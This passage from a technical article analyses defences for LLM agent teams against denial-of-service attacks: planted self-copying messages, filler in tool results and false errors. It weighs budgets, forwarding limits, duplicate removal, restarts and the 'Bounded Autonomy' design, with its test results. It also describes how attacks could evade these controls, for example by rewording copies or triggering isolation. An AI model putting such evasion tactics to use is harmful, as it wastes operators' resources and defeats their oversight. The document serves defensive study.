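The improvement may come from the higher ceiling alone. The researchers didn't test a fixed cap of 16 cents, which might have let just as many tasks finish. Tying money to progress is meant to keep an attacker who produces no progress from unlocking the extra money, but this test didn't include an attacker. It does show that an attack may need to add only a little spending. Under the fixed cap, nine tasks ran out of money without any attack, and a few cents of extra spending would probably have stopped many of the others.

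Separate budgets for each agent make false stops more likely. If each of six agents has a budget that covers 95% of its honest runs, and their demands vary independently, the chance that none of them runs out is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

About a quarter of honest team runs would then lose at least one agent. A shared budget lets an agent with a hard job use what the others leave unused, but a blocked agent can use that up too.

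### Forwarding limits and repeated messages

Email systems faced a similar problem because two misconfigured servers could send a message back and forth forever. Each server adds a line to the header of every email it handles, and a server that finds too many of these lines rejects the message. The internet's mail standard suggests a threshold of at least 100, because legitimate messages sometimes pass through many servers.

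A team could use a much lower limit. In the six-agent chain from the CORBA example, a limit of two forwards would let a message that enters at one end reach the second and third agents, but would protect the other three. In a six-agent star, the same limit would protect no one, because a message can get from any agent to all the others in two forwards. If the message entered at an outer agent, a limit of one would protect the other four outer agents, but the centre would still receive it.

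The limit also can't be lower than the longest path that legitimate work takes. In the four-stage pipeline, the researcher's material passes through three handovers before it reaches the editor.

Counting is harder for agents than for email because an agent writes a new message, even when it copies the old text, while a mail server passes on the same one. The program has to keep the count itself, for example by giving each message a count one higher than that of the message that prompted it. If a writer sends six drafts and a reviewer replies to each, the count reaches 12, so a low limit would end legitimate revisions. The count could also restart from zero if a blocked agent takes another turn without a new message to prompt it.

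Removing repeated messages avoids some of these problems. The program compares each outgoing message with earlier ones and withholds any duplicates. The first copy always gets through, so at least one other agent may read it. Agents whose messages are withheld still take turns and use tokens. Rewording a message also evades the check.

Removing duplicate messages can also cause a stall. If the reviewer sends the same one-word approval for two drafts and the program discards the second, the writer keeps waiting for it. Exempting short messages from removal, or comparing only messages about the same draft, would avoid this. No one appears to have published a test of forwarding limits or duplicate removal against a self-copying message in a team of agents.

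### Checking progress from outside

A no-progress check compares what the team has produced at two moments and stops the run if nothing useful has changed. Asking a model to do this is unreliable. *Beyond Max Tokens* tested two methods, asking the attacked models whether they should abort their own behaviour and having two safety models read the record of each run. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, because the extra steps looked like a required part of the job.

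Ordinary code can count verified findings, passing tests or changed records instead. If the flood-defence team exchanges 30 messages while the number of verified findings stays at four, the program can stop it. An attacker might respond by planting a page that lists hundreds of minor floods, which would give the researcher something new to report in every turn. The program could prevent this by counting only items on a list that someone wrote before the run, since a tenth minor flood wouldn't fill any gap on that list.

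Legitimate work can also go a long time without measurable progress. A researcher may need 20 searches to find one old document, so a check that stops the run after ten would prevent slow jobs like this from finishing. The program could instead pause and ask a person, but an attacker who can trigger the pause can still delay the work.

### Isolation and a clean restart

The program isolates a suspect agent by stopping calls to the agent's model, withholding its messages and keeping its log. An attacker who knows what triggers isolation could use it to remove a stage from a pipeline, for example by getting the fact-checker to quote a suspicious sentence. Isolation therefore works better when another agent can take over the task with a fresh context.

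A checkpoint is a saved state from which a run can continue. Suppose the program saves one after every round, the planted text enters in round 3, and an alarm sounds in round 9. The checkpoints from rounds 3 to 8 all contain the text, so a program that loads the newest one resumes the stall. Recovery requires a checkpoint from before round 3, and shared memory and files must also be free of the text.

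Rebuilding the context from verified results is safer than restoring an old conversation. The program can copy the dates, figures and source links that passed a check into fixed fields, which leave little room for a malicious instruction. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that agents can work from such a record. They used rule-based code to replace old tool results with short factual summaries. On tasks that needed those earlier results, agents completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with another. When the old results were deleted instead, agents completed 2 of 12 with each provider.

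A restart can't undo actions outside the team. If the writer has already emailed a draft to the council, restoring an earlier state may make it send the email again. The program has to check what happened before it repeats anything.

### How does Bounded Autonomy combine these controls?

*Bounded Autonomy* describes the most complete defence of this kind, in which a trusted program called the host controls the agent's progress and spending.

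1. Before the run, the host loads a fixed graph of subtasks. Each subtask has a list of allowed tools, a token account and a completion condition that the agent can't see. The agent may plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks or change the order.
2. When a subtask ends, the host checks the result in the real records, such as an order database. Only a confirmed result unlocks the next subtask. A statement from the agent or a tool that the work is complete has no effect.
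3. The host replaces the conversation from the finished subtask with a short set of facts, which it selects by fixed rules. The full transcript stays in a log that the model doesn't read again.
4. Each subtask receives its token budget once. Retrying, restarting or renaming the agent doesn't renew it.
5. Every model and tool call goes through a gateway. For a model call, the gateway reserves the largest number of tokens the call could use, sends it, and then charges for the actual use. It delivers the result only after checking it.
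6. If a subtask runs out of tokens, repeats the same error or makes no verified progress, the host freezes it. It can try again with tokens from a separate recovery pool, which holds 10% of the run's total. A run gets at most three attempts, one at a time, and nothing refills the pool.

Before attempting recovery, the host finds out which actions took place. It doesn't repeat successful ones, and it doesn't blindly retry an action whose result it can't establish. It then gives the agent a fresh context built from confirmed facts.

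A budget must cover the tokens a subtask has already used plus the gateway's reservation for the next call. For example, a subtask might make three model calls that read 10,000, 12,000 and 13,000 tokens and write 500 each, using 36,500 tokens in all. For each call, the gateway reserves the input plus the maximum output, which was 16,000 tokens for one of the models in the tests. Before the third call, the subtask has used 23,000 tokens and needs a reservation of 29,000, so it needs a credit of 52,000. With the 2% margin from the experiments, the budget would be 53,040.

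Suppose a hostile tool adds 64 KiB of filler, or about 16,000 tokens, after the first call. The next call would need to reserve roughly 44,000 tokens, but only 42,540 remain, so the gateway refuses it before the operator has paid for any of the filler.

To set real budgets, the researchers recorded honest runs and used the most demanding subtask in each task, which reduces the problem of many separate budgets that each fail occasionally. Their formula treats a failed training task as having infinite demand, and with the 58 training tasks for banking it allows only one such failure. It's unclear how the training runs stayed within that limit, because the agent without the full defence succeeded only 45% of the time on the banking test tasks. The researchers may have repeated training runs until they succeeded, but they don't say.

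### What did the tests find?

The researchers used 127 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, covering airlines, retail, telecoms, banking and a small mock set. They compared an agent that had the full defence with one that had the same task graph but none of the other controls. The table shows the results with Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task, graph only | Tokens per task, full defence | Tasks completed, graph only | Tasks completed, full defence |
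|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| 128 KiB of text added to the context up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| 512 KiB of filler in one tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points higher than with the defence | 3 points lower than without it |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The defence worked best against the huge tool result, where it saved 77% of the tokens and reduced task completion only slightly. It saved only 5% under the false errors, partly because four errors didn't waste many tokens to begin with. Task completion was worst under repeated additions to the context. The defence saved tokens there, but more than half the users got no successful result, compared with about a quarter when there was no attack.

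That attack may also have been weaker than its name, "persistent context amplification", suggests. It raised the average by about 95,000 tokens with up to four additions, or about 24,000 per addition if all four were made. At four characters per token, reading 128 KiB even once takes about 33,000 tokens, so either the text didn't stay in the context for long or many runs ended early.

The recovery pool made a large difference. These figures average over all intensities of each attack:

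| Attack | Tasks completed without recovery | Tasks completed with recovery | Share of the recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| Large tool result | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| False errors | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Without recovery, the budgets themselves caused tasks to fail. The agent with only the task graph completed 57% of tasks under the strongest version of the added-context attack, while the agent with budgets but no recovery averaged 21% across all versions, including the weakest. An operator who copies the budgets from this design but leaves out the recovery pool may therefore get cheaper runs and far more failures.

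On honest tasks, the full defence used 0.2% more tokens than the task graph alone with Qwen and 1.4% fewer with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's completion rate rose from 83% to 86%. The token overhead was highest in telecoms, at 9.1% with Qwen and 4.6% with DeepSeek. Both setups included the task graph, so the comparison doesn't measure the graph's own effect. The researchers didn't report how much delay the gateway adds or how much work it takes to write a task graph and completion conditions for each kind of job.

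DeepSeek showed a similar pattern under attack. The defence cut the cost of the largest tool result by about 74% but also reduced completion under the strongest attacks of all three kinds.

### Would this protect a team?

The experiments involved one agent under a host that the attacker couldn't compromise. The results also depend on every call going through the gateway and on the provider's token counts being accurate. Under the same assumptions, the limit on total spending should hold for a team, because the gateway counts tokens regardless of which agent makes the call and reserves them so that simultaneous calls can't overspend.

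The short factual handovers should also make it harder for a blocking message to spread. If agents communicate only through facts that the host selects, a planted passage has no obvious way to get from the researcher's subtask to the writer's. But many teams discuss their work while they do it, and a design that allows free messages between subtasks lacks this protection.

One-time budgets cause a new problem when agents exchange messages, because reading a message uses up the reader's budget. A blocked researcher agent could send the planner long messages until the planner's budget ran out. Deducting each message from the sender's budget instead, once for every recipient, would make the researcher run out first.

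The recovery pool is even less suited to a team. It allows only three attempts in the whole run, so it couldn't repair six blocked agents one by one. An attacker who interrupted three early subtasks would leave no attempts for later ones. A team needs a way to restart as a group and a larger recovery pool.

Completion is also harder to verify, because the host has no equivalent of an order database to check a page on flood defences against, and a person would have to judge whatever code can't check. There is therefore a good case for using *Bounded Autonomy* in teams to contain costs, but a much weaker one for using it to get the work completed.

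### A six-agent example

This illustrative example uses assumed numbers. A planner at the centre of a star works with five other agents. In each round, every agent takes one turn, and the job normally takes eight rounds, or 48 turns. In round 3, a researcher opens a planted page and sends the planner a self-copying message. The planner becomes blocked in round 4 and the remaining agents in round 5.

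If a cap of 25 rounds is the only safeguard, the team takes 150 turns and produces nothing. A cap of ten rounds would cut that to 60 turns, but the user would still get no page, and jobs that aren't under attack would have only two spare rounds.

Now suppose the team has a budget of 100 turns, with 36 reserved for recovery, enough to redo everything after round 2. The program also removes repeated messages. It delivers the first copy in round 3. In round 4, the planner sends five copies and the researcher sends one. The program withholds all six and freezes the run. It then rebuilds the agents' contexts from the results it had verified by the end of round 2, leaving out the planted page, and the team finishes in another 36 turns.

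| Controls and attack | Turns used | Turns wasted | Page finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 25 rounds alone | 150 | 150 | No |
| Cap of 10 rounds alone | 60 | 60 | No |
| Budget, duplicate removal and clean restart | 60 | 12 | Yes |
| The same, but the agents reword each copy | 100 | 52 | Yes |
| The same with exact copies, but each of three restarts opens the planted page again | 60 | 60 | No |

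When the agents reword the message, the duplicate check misses it, and the team uses all 64 turns of its ordinary allowance before it restarts. The reserve is then just large enough for the 36 turns of work the team must do. If the operator had reserved only 10% of the budget, as in *Bounded Autonomy*, the team would have had ten turns for that work and would have failed.

Two of the rows show 60 turns with all the controls in place, but only one has a finished page. The difference is whether the program can identify which outside page to exclude. To do that, it has to log every outside page each agent opens and the turn in which the agent opened it. If it can't identify which page caused the stall, it can exclude every outside page opened since the last verified result, provided the team can find what it needs elsewhere.
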